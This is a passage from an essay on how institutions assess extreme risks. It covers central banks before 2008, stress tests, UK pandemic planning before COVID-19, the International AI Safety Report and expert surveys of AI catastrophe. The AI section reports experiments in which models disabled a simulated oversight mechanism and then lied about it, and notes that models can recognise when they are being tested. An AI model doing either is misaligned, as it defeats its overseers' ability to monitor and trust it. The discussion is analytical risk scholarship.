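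As late as December 2007, the committee showed little awareness that a serious financial crisis was developing, according to *Why the Federal Reserve Failed to See the 2008 Financial Crisis* (2014), a summary of an earlier version of the study. Fligstein attributes this to the members' use of macroeconomic theory to make sense of the economy, which made it hard for them to connect falling house prices, subprime loans and the securities that banks had built from those loans. If they had been frightened but unwilling to say so in public, the meeting transcripts should show more fear. Members knew that the Federal Reserve would release the transcripts after about five years, so they may have held something back, but they probably did not hide a conviction that the banking system was about to fail.

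The wish for agreement may still have played a part. Conversable Economist's *What Was the Federal Reserve Thinking in Summer 2008* (2014) reports research by Golub, Kaya and Reay, who found that participants in Federal Reserve meetings aimed for unanimity and gave short presentations in turn, a format that did little to encourage challenges. A group that rarely argues can keep a mistaken framework for a long time, even if no one suppresses doubts.

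The Bank of England shared some of these assumptions. John Gieve, who chaired the board that oversaw the Bank's stability reports, recalled in *Seven Lessons From The Last Three Years* (2009) a wide consensus before the crisis "that economics had discovered the right way to manage the economy".

Protecting dissenters would have helped the IMF, which had several, but it does little for a committee in which nobody is alarmed. Such a committee needs people who use a different framework, or a procedure that makes it examine disasters it does not expect. Stress tests were supposed to be such a procedure.

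### Why the stress tests were so mild

A stress test estimates how much banks would lose in a hypothetical disaster. The tester chooses a shock, such as a recession, works out how many borrowers would default and how far asset prices would fall, and compares the losses with the banks' capital. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its shareholders and absorbs losses first. Regulators usually ask for "severe but plausible" scenarios, which leaves the tester a lot of room to decide what qualifies.

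The Bank of England published the results of several such tests in April 2007. The last column below applies these results to a bank with core capital equal to 8% of its risk-weighted assets. This was about the median for large British banks, and the international minimum was 4%.

| Scenario | Loss as a share of core capital | Capital ratio afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One vulnerability on its own | 10–25% | 6.0–7.2% |
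| Severe global slowdown | 30–40% | 4.8–5.6% |
| Severe flu pandemic | 30–50% | 4.0–5.6% |

The typical bank would have stayed at or above the minimum in every scenario. But the calculation is little guide to whether anyone would keep lending to a bank that had just lost half its capital. The Bank had acknowledged in 2006 that its method accounted for bad loans better than for a loss of funding. In September 2007 the mortgage lender Northern Rock needed emergency support because it could no longer get enough funding.

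The slowdown in the table was also too mild. In the table, the British economy shrank by at most 1.5% a year, but in 2009 it actually shrank by more than 4%. *Why Banks Failed the Stress Test* (Haldane, 2009) helps to explain the choice. Andrew Haldane, the Bank's director for financial stability, noted that regulators required banks to test themselves against a once-in-25-years shock. The worst growth figure in the 25 years before 2007 was −1.4%, while the average once-in-25-years figure over the record since 1857 was −3.8%.

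Haldane called this disaster myopia, the tendency to underestimate dangers that have not occurred for a long time. Banks had fitted their models to a decade of unusual calm. In August 2007 the finance chief of Goldman Sachs said that his firm was seeing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". If daily losses followed the bell curve, a loss of even about seven standard deviations would occur roughly once in the lifetime of the universe. It is more sensible to conclude that the model was wrong, as Ord and colleagues' formula for flawed arguments also implies.

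Haldane counted three truly systemic crises, in 1987, 1998 and 2007, roughly ten years apart. At that rate, the chance of at least one in any three-year period is about 27%. The large British banks survived the first two, so a crisis that threatened them was less likely, but the record gives little reason to call the risk "remote".

Bankers also had little reason to look for bad news. Some years before the crisis, the Bank and the financial regulator invited firms to discuss their stress tests, which were very modest. One banker explained that nobody had any incentive to show management severe results, because in a disaster that bad the staff would lose their bonuses and perhaps their jobs, and the government would have to rescue the bank anyway. The officials were aghast, but Haldane thought events had proved the banker "spot-on".

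This is one person's remark, retold by an official whose own institution had also underestimated the danger. Haldane admits that the authorities' tests were also too mild, even though officials did not have bonuses at stake in the same way. The Evaluation Office found that IMF teams chose mild shocks partly because governments were sensitive about the results and partly because people struggled with "thinking the unthinkable".

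Haldane wanted the authorities to set the same extreme scenarios for all banks, and he wanted banks to publish the results. He also supported reverse stress tests, in which a bank assumes that it has failed and works out what could have caused the failure. This avoids the argument over whether a scenario is plausible enough to include, at least until the bank has to decide how to respond to that scenario.

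### Putting a number on a bad year

Since the crisis, the IMF and several central banks have adopted growth-at-risk, a measure of the lower tail of an economic forecast. It is usually the growth rate that the economy has a 5% chance of falling below. Economists estimate it from the past relationship between growth and financial conditions, such as the cost of borrowing and the amount of debt.

Suppose a central bank expects growth of 2.5% next year and puts growth-at-risk, the rate that growth should fall below in only about one year in twenty, at −1%. If debt then builds up, the bank might still expect 2.5% but lower growth-at-risk to −3%. A finance minister would see no change in an ordinary forecast, but would learn from growth-at-risk that a bad year would now be much worse. If the bank published growth-at-risk, others could also check its estimates over time by counting how often growth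 fell below them.

The measure still doesn't show how bad the worst 5% of outcomes could get. A one-in-a-hundred slump might shrink the economy by 5% or by 15% without changing the published number. The measure also depends on the period the data cover. Haldane's figures allow a rough comparison. Between 1998 and 2007, British growth averaged 2.9% with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. On a bell curve, growth-at-risk would be 2.9 − 1.645 × 0.6, or about +1.9%, so the economy would still grow at a fairly good rate in a one-in-twenty bad year. The record since 1857 has an average of 2.0% and a standard deviation of 2.7 points, which gives about −2.4%. Using the longer record lowers the average by less than one percentage point but growth-at-risk by more than four.

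## British pandemic planning before COVID-19

British officials who prepared for pandemics had to choose a scenario to plan for that was severe but plausible, much as regulators did for bank stress tests. In 2019 their worst case was 820,000 deaths for a new strain of influenza and 200 deaths for any other new infectious disease. A new coronavirus reached the country a few months later. By June 2023 the country had officially recorded more than 225,000 deaths involving COVID-19.

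Heather Hallett, the retired judge who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, concluded in its *Module 1 report* (2024) that Britain had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". The inquiry has published many of the classified papers behind these figures.

### The reasonable worst case and the risk grid

Before 2019 a unit of the Cabinet Office, the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, coordinated a classified assessment of emergencies that might hit the country within five years. From 2008 it also released a public version, the National Risk Register. For each hazard, the responsible department took expert advice and wrote a reasonable worst case, the most severe scenario that planners judged plausible enough to prepare for. Officials scored each scenario for likelihood and impact and plotted it on a grid. They left out anything with less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening in five years.

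The 2014 entry for new diseases, now public in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Emerging infectious diseases* (2024), is a typical example. Officials based it on SARS, a coronavirus disease that spread from China in 2002 and 2003. They imagined travellers bringing a similar disease home and infecting their families and some hospital staff. They assumed 2,000 casualties and a fatality rate of up to 10%, so at most 200 people would die. They gave this scenario an impact score of three and a likelihood score of three, the latter meaning a chance of between 1 in 200 and 1 in 20 over five years.

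One point on a grid can't represent a range of outcomes. The coastal town in the earlier example could have plotted its 14% chance of a £100 million flood or its 1% chance of a £10 billion flood, but not both. If it had plotted the likelier flood, it would have left out most of its expected damage.

In *Written evidence (RSK0092)*, Hilton told a House of Lords committee that scoring risks on a capped five-point scale plays down those with high impact. A disaster that kills ten thousand people and one that kills a million can both score five. Hilton also objected that officials had based the influenza scenario on what was reasonable to plan for, and not only on how bad a pandemic could be.

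### 820,000 deaths or 200

Hallett's report gives the number of deaths in each reasonable worst case.

| Year of assessment | Pandemic influenza | Other new infectious disease |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101 to 1,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

The chair of the Lords committee told the House of Lords (2023) that its members had been advised that a coronavirus pandemic "might lead to up to 100 fatalities", an even lower figure than the 200 deaths in the classified entries. Those entries described an outbreak that doctors would bring under control, so the 200 deaths were not a forecast for a pandemic, and the government had no estimate of what a coronavirus pandemic would do.

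The gap between the two columns is also partly artificial, because they rest on different assumptions about the response. Officials assumed that nothing would slow the influenza, because they found the effect of countermeasures too hard to predict. For the other disease, they assumed in 2019 that basic contact tracing would work, and Hallett infers that they had assumed the same in 2014 and 2016.

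The influenza entry could easily have made ministers too worried. In 2018 a senior official told Matt Hancock, the new health secretary, that the chance of an influenza pandemic was 3% in any year, because there had been three in the twentieth century. The same note gave a reasonable worst case of 750,000 deaths. Multiplying the two gives 22,500 expected deaths a year. The three pandemics killed about 228,000, 5,000 and 37,500 people in Britain, an average of roughly 90,000. At a 3% annual chance, that average gives 2,700 expected deaths a year. Allowing for population growth would narrow the difference but not close it. The 3% was the chance of any influenza pandemic, and the chance of one that killed 750,000 people must have been much lower.

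### How the larger outbreak was lost

The expert advice behind the entry for new diseases was more guarded than the entry itself. In February 2013 the Advisory Committee on Dangerous Pathogens told the Department of Health that such an event was "likely", but that beyond this "no estimate of likelihood or impact could at this stage be suggested". The IPCC had said much the same about ice sheets in 2007. The department still used the numbers from SARS. Officials recorded in 2014 that the committee had endorsed those numbers, so the advisers may be partly to blame.

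SARS killed 774 people worldwide, so 200 deaths in Britain alone would have looked severe to anyone thinking of it. But SARS was a poor guide to the worst that could happen, because health authorities had stopped it. Influenza pandemics had a separate entry, and officials filled the entry for new diseases mostly with outbreaks that had stayed small. A longer list of past diseases would have suggested a much higher limit. HIV, which was also once a new disease, has killed more than 25,000 people in Britain. The "Russian flu" of 1889 to 1894, which may have been a coronavirus, killed about 132,000 there.

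By 2018 the officials had switched to MERS, another coronavirus disease, which had caused 186 cases and 38 deaths in South Korea in 2015. In a form that the inquiry released as *Risk assessment template* (2023), they rated their confidence in the scenario's likelihood as "low" and acknowledged that sustained spread of a new airborne disease was "possible". The form also had spaces for variations on the main scenario. The officials used three for Ebola, mosquito-borne diseases, and a group that included HIV and drug-resistant gonorrhoea, and left a fourth blank. None of the variations was an airborne disease that escaped control. In the 2019 version, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) also released, they added that control "cannot be guaranteed and a wider outbreak is possible", but they gave the wider outbreak no number and did not place it on the grid.

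At the likelihood officials chose in 2014, the entry's 200 deaths come to between one and ten expected deaths over five years. Adding a scenario with a 1% chance that a new disease would spread out of control and kill 200,000 people would have added 2,000 expected deaths. The 1% is invented, but Jimmy Whitworth, an expert witness at the inquiry, said that a coronavirus pandemic had been a "reasonable bet" before 2020. A 1% chance is also 200 times the cutoff for including a risk, so the cutoff doesn't explain the omission.

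The short time horizon probably contributed. The government had a separate 20-year assessment of security risks, but it generally put infectious diseases in the five-year one, and by 2018 the form covered only two years. A short horizon favours diseases that are already circulating. The officials chose MERS partly because of its "current risk" and saw SARS as less of a threat because it had died out. That reasoning is sensible for SARS itself over two years, but it does not help with a disease that is not yet known.

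Katharine Hammond, who ran the Secretariat from 2016 to 2020, gave the inquiry a more practical reason for relying on so few scenarios: her staff lacked the capacity to develop several for pandemics, and she thought it was better to build general capabilities and adapt them. This might have worked if the capabilities had been general, but Public Health England, the agency responsible for infectious disease, planned to test and trace a few hundred people at most.

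### What the advisers were asked

The scientists on the government's committees mostly answered the questions that officials sent them. Peter Horby, who chaired the committee on new respiratory viruses from 2018, said its members had "no expectation or explicit encouragement" to look beyond those questions. Wendy Barclay, a virologist on the same committee, said officials filled its agendas, which left no time to consider viruses other than influenza. As far as Andrew Pollard knew, the health department never asked his vaccination committee to plan for any other kind of pandemic.

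Jonathan Van-Tam, Horby's predecessor, defended this arrangement, arguing that an advisory committee should keep to its brief and that departments should think harder about what they ask. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, preferred to leave advisers about a fifth of their time for subjects the government had not raised. Hallett agreed with Whitty. The history of the SARS figure suggests they are right, because an official who expects new diseases to cause only small outbreaks is unlikely to ask a committee about large ones.

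### Exercise Cygnus and the tail on the grid

Underreporting was only part of the problem. Britain was not ready even for an influenza pandemic, although officials had estimated a catastrophic toll and, from 2005, had consistently called it the most significant civil emergency risk the country faced.

In October 2016 the government rehearsed an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus, which lasted three days and involved more than 950 people. The exercise began in the seventh week of an imagined outbreak that would affect up to half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths. The organisers concluded that Britain's plans were "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic".

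Ministers discussed pandemic influenza the following February, but the record of the meeting contains no mention of that conclusion. They asked for planning around different kinds of pandemic and for work on more radical ways to control transmission, but officials left both out of the work plan. The board in charge of the work did not meet for a year after November 2018. A witness told the inquiry that about six of the 22 lessons from Cygnus had led to no completed action and eight had been only partly carried out.

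The planners also treated most of the deaths as unavoidable. In the 2011 national strategy, they aimed to "cope with" 210,000 to 315,000 additional deaths in 15 weeks and doubted that any measure could do much to stop the spread. Hancock told the inquiry that this was a bigger mistake than preparing for the wrong virus. He had been health secretary for 18 months when the pandemic began, so he had an interest in blaming a strategy he had inherited. But his predecessor, Jeremy Hunt, agreed with him, and Whitty said he "half" agreed.

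Exercise Alice, a smaller rehearsal the same year, dealt with MERS. The participants discussed quarantine and asked for a briefing on how South Korea had handled its outbreak. Nobody wrote the briefing, and the health department did not assign any of the 12 resulting actions to anyone. British officials used the South Korean outbreak, which killed 38 people, as their worst case. The South Koreans treated it as a warning of something worse and expanded their laboratories and isolation wards. In January 2020 they were able to find and isolate COVID-19 cases quickly.

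### Moderation, imagination or method

Many witnesses blamed groupthink, including the former prime minister David Cameron, Hunt and Whitty. Jenny Harries, then head of the UK Health Security Agency, and the historian Claas Kirchhelle rejected the idea. Hallett thought groupthink was partly responsible but noted that the word is "simply a description of an outcome", an objection that the IMF's staff had also made in 2011. She identified three mistaken beliefs that ministers and officials shared: that the country was well prepared, that plans for influenza would work for any pandemic, and that they did not need to study measures such as lockdowns in advance. An international index published in 2019 ranked Britain second in the world for health security, which must have encouraged them.

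There is little sign that a norm of moderation kept the larger outbreak out of the assessment. The department whose scenario for new diseases had 200 deaths also had one for influenza with 820,000, so it was willing to use alarming numbers. Hallett's report gives no example of an adviser who pressed for a coronavirus pandemic scenario and had to back down. Mark Walport, the government's chief scientific adviser until 2017, complained repeatedly that the assessments neglected prevention, and said he had begun "to sound like a broken record". Officials did little about his complaint, but nobody seems to have silenced him.

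Hallett rejected some government witnesses' description of COVID-19 as a "black swan", a disaster beyond reasonable foresight, because SARS and MERS had made a coronavirus pandemic foreseeable. The best evidence against blaming a failure of imagination is that officials themselves wrote in 2018 that sustained airborne spread was possible, so they had imagined it at least briefly.

That leaves the method as the main cause. It required one scenario per hazard, and the officials took that scenario from the last outbreak. The method doesn't explain everything, since the officials had a blank space in their form that they could have used. They may not have seen the need because they believed the influenza plans would cover any pandemic.

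The omission looks more obvious in hindsight than it was at the time. Whitworth and another expert witness, Charlotte Hammer, told the inquiry that nobody could reasonably expect a country to be fully prepared for an unknown disease on this scale. Hallett accepted this, but criticised the government for having no scenario for such a disease. That criticism would have been just as valid if COVID-19 had never appeared.

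The wish for agreement may have mattered more once the pandemic began. SAGE, the group of scientists that advises ministers in emergencies, usually gave them a consensus view with a range of possibilities. Whitty thought it would be unhelpful to make ministers choose between rival scientific opinions "in the heat of an emergency". Michael Gove, then a minister, would have preferred ministers to ask for the debate as well as the leading view. Both positions are reasonable, and they conflict less if ministers hear the scientific disagreements before an emergency, as Hallett recommends.

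*Covid Inquiry* (Dunton, 2025) reports that the inquiry's second report found that all four UK governments failed to appreciate the scale of the threat in early 2020. Their delay may have led to more than 20,000 deaths. Mark Sedwill, then the country's most senior civil servant, blamed part of the delay on the government being too focused on how likely the reasonable worst case was, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*. The second report also recommended open recruitment of experts to SAGE, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Covid-19 Inquiry* (2025). That would widen the range of opinion in the group, though its members could still agree on a single view before speaking to ministers.

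### A louder warning, and two false alarms

Other experts did publish warnings about the tail risk. In September 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, which the World Bank and the World Health Organization had set up, released its first report, *A World at Risk*. CEPI's announcement of the same title quotes the report's warning of a "fast-moving airborne pandemic that could kill up to 80 million people". COVID-19 has since caused an estimated 22 million excess deaths.

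The warning seems to have changed little in Britain. The board for pandemic influenza met that November, after its year-long break, and not again until 23 January 2020. But this is hardly a fair test of the warning's effect, because doctors in Wuhan found the first cluster of cases only three months after the report came out, and no country could have built a testing system in that time. The phrase "up to 80 million" also came without a probability, so a finance minister could not have used it to decide how much to spend. British officials had given ministers both a size and a probability for influenza, and that had not been enough either.

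Governments had some reason to distrust such warnings. In early 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of a swine influenza virus that scientists thought might resemble the one behind the 1918 pandemic. President Gerald Ford announced a campaign to vaccinate the whole country, and more than 40 million Americans received the vaccine. No pandemic followed, and in December the government halted the campaign because the vaccine appeared to cause Guillain–Barré syndrome, a rare form of paralysis, in roughly one in 100,000 recipients.

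As with NASA's ozone warning, the absence of a disaster does not show that the scientists were wrong to raise the possibility. The mistake may have been in the response, since the government could have made the vaccine and stored it until there were signs that the virus was spreading. Officials who respond to a small probability with immediate action on the largest scale will usually turn out to have overreacted, even if the probability was right.

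The 2009 influenza pandemic was mild. That July, British officials published a reasonable worst case of 65,000 deaths, but the official toll was 457. The WHO had declared a pandemic based on how widely the virus had spread, not how deadly it was. Critics, including the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, accused the WHO of causing needless fear and wasting public money on vaccines, and complained that some of its advisers had links to drug companies. An independent review in 2011 found faults in the WHO's response but no evidence of wrongdoing.

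Deirdre Hine, who reviewed the British response to the 2009 swine flu pandemic, reported unease that people were reading the reasonable worst case as a prediction. In 2009 this confusion made a scenario of 65,000 deaths look like an exaggerated forecast, and ten years later it made a scenario of 200 deaths look like an upper limit. Hallett shares the earlier concern about false alarms and warns that closer surveillance will produce more of them.

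### Changes to the method since 2020

In 2021 the Royal Academy of Engineering reviewed the assessment for the government. It recommended using several scenarios for each risk and relying less on likelihood, which is often too uncertain to rank risks by. That December the House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee published *Preparing for Extreme Risks*. The Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022) said that ministers agreed with the "spirit" of the committee's report.

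The 2022 assessment had more general scenarios for pandemics and new diseases, which corrected the most obvious gap. Hallett welcomed this but called the changes a work in progress, because officials still had not shown how they would choose a representative range of scenarios or deal with risks that set off other risks. She also recommended regular use of red teams, groups of outsiders who look for flaws in official plans. A 2011 government review had suggested them for unlikely, high-impact risks. Red teams might well have asked why the worst case for a new disease was so close to the last outbreak.

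The government now publishes more of its reasoning. It calls its approach "transparent by default" in *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), and the UK Health Security Agency's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026) covers health threats in more detail. The HSRA looks five years ahead, and a pandemic with a 1% chance each year has about a 5% chance of happening in that time, so the assessment can still cover it if officials write a scenario for it.

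## The International AI Safety Report and expert surveys of AI catastrophe

Unlike pandemics, AI systems escaping human control have no historical record to study, so assessments of that risk have to rely on laboratory experiments, theory and expert opinion. The main official assessment is the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at a summit at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. An interim version came out in May 2024, followed by full editions in January 2025 and February 2026. Several research groups have also asked AI experts individually how likely a catastrophe is, so readers can compare the report's wording with what experts believe.

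### How far the report copies the IPCC

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, chairs the report. As Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, more than 30 people wrote the latest edition and had full discretion over its content. Governments nominate members of an advisory panel but do not choose the writers. According to Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's online summary (2026), 29 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations each sent one person to the panel. The panel gives "technical feedback only", the writers incorporate comments "where appropriate", and Bengio has ultimate responsibility for the result.

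Like the IPCC, the International AI Safety Report reviews existing research and leaves policy to governments. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources notes in *International AI safety report 2026* that the report makes no specific policy recommendations. Government delegates have to approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, but they have no such power over the AI report, so a government veto would not explain any understatement of risk in it. Companies that build the most advanced systems, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, also commented on the draft, but the writers were free to ignore their comments.

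The International AI Safety Report does not use the IPCC's scales either. Its executive summary, introduction and section on loss of control use no scale of likelihood or confidence. For the 2026 edition, the writers worked with the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies expert prediction, to include forecasts of what AI systems will be able to do, so the lack of scales isn't due to an objection to forecasts.

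### The wording on loss of control

Loss of control is the most extreme risk in the International AI Safety Report, which defines it as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible".

The 2024 interim version of the International AI Safety Report stated that experts disagreed about how plausible loss of control over AI was, when it might happen and how hard it would be to prevent. The executive summary of the January 2025 edition described three groups of experts. One considered loss of control implausible, another thought it likely, and a third gave it a modest likelihood but wanted governments to pay attention because it would be so severe.

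The 2026 International AI Safety Report says that some experts find loss-of-control scenarios implausible, while others consider them "sufficiently likely that they merit attention". The second description also fits people who think loss of control will probably happen, but a reader would no longer know that they exist. The executive summary no longer covers the disagreement, and now says that current systems lack the capabilities to escape control but are improving in relevant areas.

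The International AI Safety Report also says in the chapter that some experts take seriously the "marginalisation or extinction of humanity", but its executive summary doesn't mention extinction. A minister who read only the summary would learn that people might one day lose control of AI systems, but would have to guess what could happen next. The IPCC made a similar choice in 2007, when it gave a figure for faster ice loss in a chapter but left it out of the matching table in the summary.

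The chapter gives more detail on how control could be lost. An AI system would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use it, and a deployment that gave it the opportunity. The chapter describes early signs of the first two. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release. According to the chapter, though, AI agents still failed too often on long tasks to operate alone for extended periods. The chapter uses evidence published before December 2025, and the length of task that agents could handle had been doubling about every seven months.

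Because losing control depends on three conditions in a row, disagreements about each one multiply. Suppose one expert puts their chances at 50%, 40% and 50%, each assuming the previous ones hold. That gives a 10% chance of losing control. A colleague who puts each at 10% gets 0.1%. Their estimates differ by a factor of four or five at each step and by a factor of 100 overall.

The International AI Safety Report concludes that loss of control is a risk of "uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity". This is true. It is also true that some experts find extinction plausible and others don't, but that would be true whether the first group made up 5% of the field or 95%. Giving each side a sentence is a mild form of the balance that misled newspaper readers about global warming. It could make the danger look too large or too small, depending on how many experts are on each side.

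### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report* attributes the uncertainty to what it calls the evidence dilemma. AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks arrives slowly. Governments may commit themselves to rules that don't work if they act early, or leave people unprotected if they wait for conclusive evidence. The UN's scientific panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs, described the same problem in July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

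Whether to act before a danger is proven can depend on how much the disaster would cost. In a hypothetical case, a precaution costs £1 billion, and a government thinks there is a 5% chance that the danger is real. If it waits for proof, there is a 10% chance that a real danger will cause a disaster before the proof arrives. For a disaster that costs £100 billion, the expected cost of waiting is about £0.55 billion, including the cost of taking the precaution later if it proves necessary, so waiting is cheaper. For a disaster that costs £1 trillion, the expected cost of waiting is about £5 billion, so the government should act now.

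A government can't do this calculation without at least a rough probability. The International AI Safety Report describes the dilemma well but doesn't estimate how likely loss of control is, so governments have to supply the number themselves. The report seems to acknowledge this gap, since it lists a lack of "uncertainty estimation" among the weaknesses of current research.

### What experts say when asked one by one

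The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. It brought together experts on AI, nuclear weapons and disease with "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 9%. A catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The two groups disagreed even more about AI.

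In 2023 the research group AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied. The main question was about the chance of AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the wording and result of this question, along with those from its own survey.

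For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues consulted 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and revise their own. The experts considered a list of 24 risks. For each one they knew about, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm. The top level, catastrophic, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something intangible such as democracy. For 18 of the 24 risks, the experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 2030 was at least 10%, assuming no new precautions.

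The newest results come from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the survey of May and June 2026. Respondents considered one future in which AI remains a capable assistant and another in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030.

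The table also includes a much smaller survey from February 2026 of people attending a meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields.

| Survey | Respondents | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | AI experts | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people, by 2100 | median 12% |
| Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | superforecasters | the same | median 2.1% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | median 5%, mean 16.2% |
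| Delphi study, late 2025 | experts on the risk concerned | over a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or similar, from dangerous AI capabilities, by 2030 | mean 21.5% |
| AI safety leaders, 2026 | 59 attendees | extinction or permanent disempowerment, by 2100 | median 25%, mean 34% |
| Longitudinal panel, 2026 | AI experts | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people, by 2100 | median 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |

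The longitudinal panel's median expert put the chance of a catastrophe for 2030 at 0.08% with slow progress and 1% with rapid progress. The Delphi study's figure for the same year is over 20%. The two groups considered very different events, since one that killed a tenth of humanity would be about 800 times as deadly as one that killed a million people.

That can't be the whole explanation, because the panel also considered a much smaller disaster. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage, and a one-in-four chance that, if it happened, it would happen by 2031. Together, these imply a probability of roughly 15% by 2031. Saeri's experts gave a higher probability to a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone, although a million deaths is a far higher threshold than 50. Their definition also included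 damage to rights and democracy, and losses that built up over several years, but they were probably more worried than the panel as well.

### Means, medians and missing replies

Half the researchers who answered AI Impacts' main question gave 5% or less, but the mean was more than three times as high, so the more worried half must have averaged at least 27%. Someone who saw only the median would learn almost nothing about that half, while someone who saw only the mean might think a typical researcher expects a one-in-six chance of disaster. As with the ten experts in the earlier example, the choice between mean and median matters about as much as the opinions. Surveys are also hard to compare because Saeri's team reports means and the longitudinal panel reports medians.

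People who worry about AI may be more willing to answer questions about it. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* is an extreme case because it polled people whose careers focus on such risks, and a commenter there noted that this group "selects for high concern". The Harvard audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk* averaged 50.5% before the event they had come to hear. Saeri and colleagues found some of their experts through a public self-nomination form. Of the 826 people whose invitations they could track, 20% completed the survey. The researchers acknowledge that volunteers may be more concerned than other experts.

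AI Impacts' survey had a response rate of about 15%, but the case for trusting it is stronger. Its lead researcher, Katja Grace, writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation didn't mention risk and that about 95% of those who started the survey reached the end. Respondents who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines had the same median, 5%, so people already worried about AI weren't producing that result. It also means many answers came from people who had hardly considered the subject.

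In the worst case, everyone who ignored the invitation would have answered zero. The median for all the researchers would then be zero, but the mean would still be about 2.4%. It is unlikely that all the non-respondents are so confident. Some of the non-response may even have lowered the estimates, because researchers who had studied in Asia were less likely to reply and gave higher estimates when they did.

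### How the wording moves the answer

AI Impacts randomly gave some researchers a different version of its question, about extinction or disempowerment caused by humans' inability to control AI. Their median answer was 10%, compared with 5% for the original version. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so the probability of the outcome from that cause can't be higher than the total. Naming a specific cause presumably made the outcome easier to imagine. The discrepancy suggests that either figure is accurate to within a factor of two at best.

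Other questions asked respondents to assume that someone builds AI that outperforms humans at every task. On that assumption, 38% gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main association of AI researchers, told Scientific American in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he had refused to take part because many of the questions came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He later became a senior adviser to the 2026 International AI Safety Report.

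Surveys can find little worry about extinction when the question doesn't mention it. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers "What worries you most about AI?", and about 3% named existential risk. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* presents this as very different from the headlines about doom. But the finding is compatible with AI Impacts' result, because a researcher could put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. The London survey also had a response rate of only 4%, according to Grace.

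Even professional forecasters can misreport an answer. In 2025 the longitudinal panel's organisers wrote that experts gave a 23% probability to rapid AI progress by 2030, but they had asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that rapid progress best described events. *Introducing LEAP* records that the institute corrected its report after readers objected. An expert who is certain that 23% of colleagues will choose "rapid" might also be certain that those colleagues will be wrong.

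### Disagreement that survives discussion

Better wording would not remove the disagreement. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an experiment in which 22 people spent time working through each other's arguments about an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The concerned participants put the probability at 20% and the sceptics at 0.12%, and neither group changed its estimate much. They also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would bring their estimates closer together. One of the best would narrow the gap by about one percentage point. The groups were much closer on the next thousand years, with the sceptics giving a 30% chance of severe harm to humanity and the concerned group 40%. Much of their disagreement therefore seems to be about how soon things could go wrong.

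*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) found that about half the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the rest came from each expert's own uncertainty. The experts' backgrounds may contribute to the disagreement. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that they tended to see AI either as a controllable tool or as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would have reason to seek things like self-preservation. Still, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

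### How much evidence to demand

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that high standards of evidence can delay action on the risks that are hardest to study. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more research to postpone regulation. AI companies are well placed to do the same, because they control access to their systems and decide which findings to publish. The paper recommends that governments begin with rules that produce evidence, such as requirements to document and report risks.

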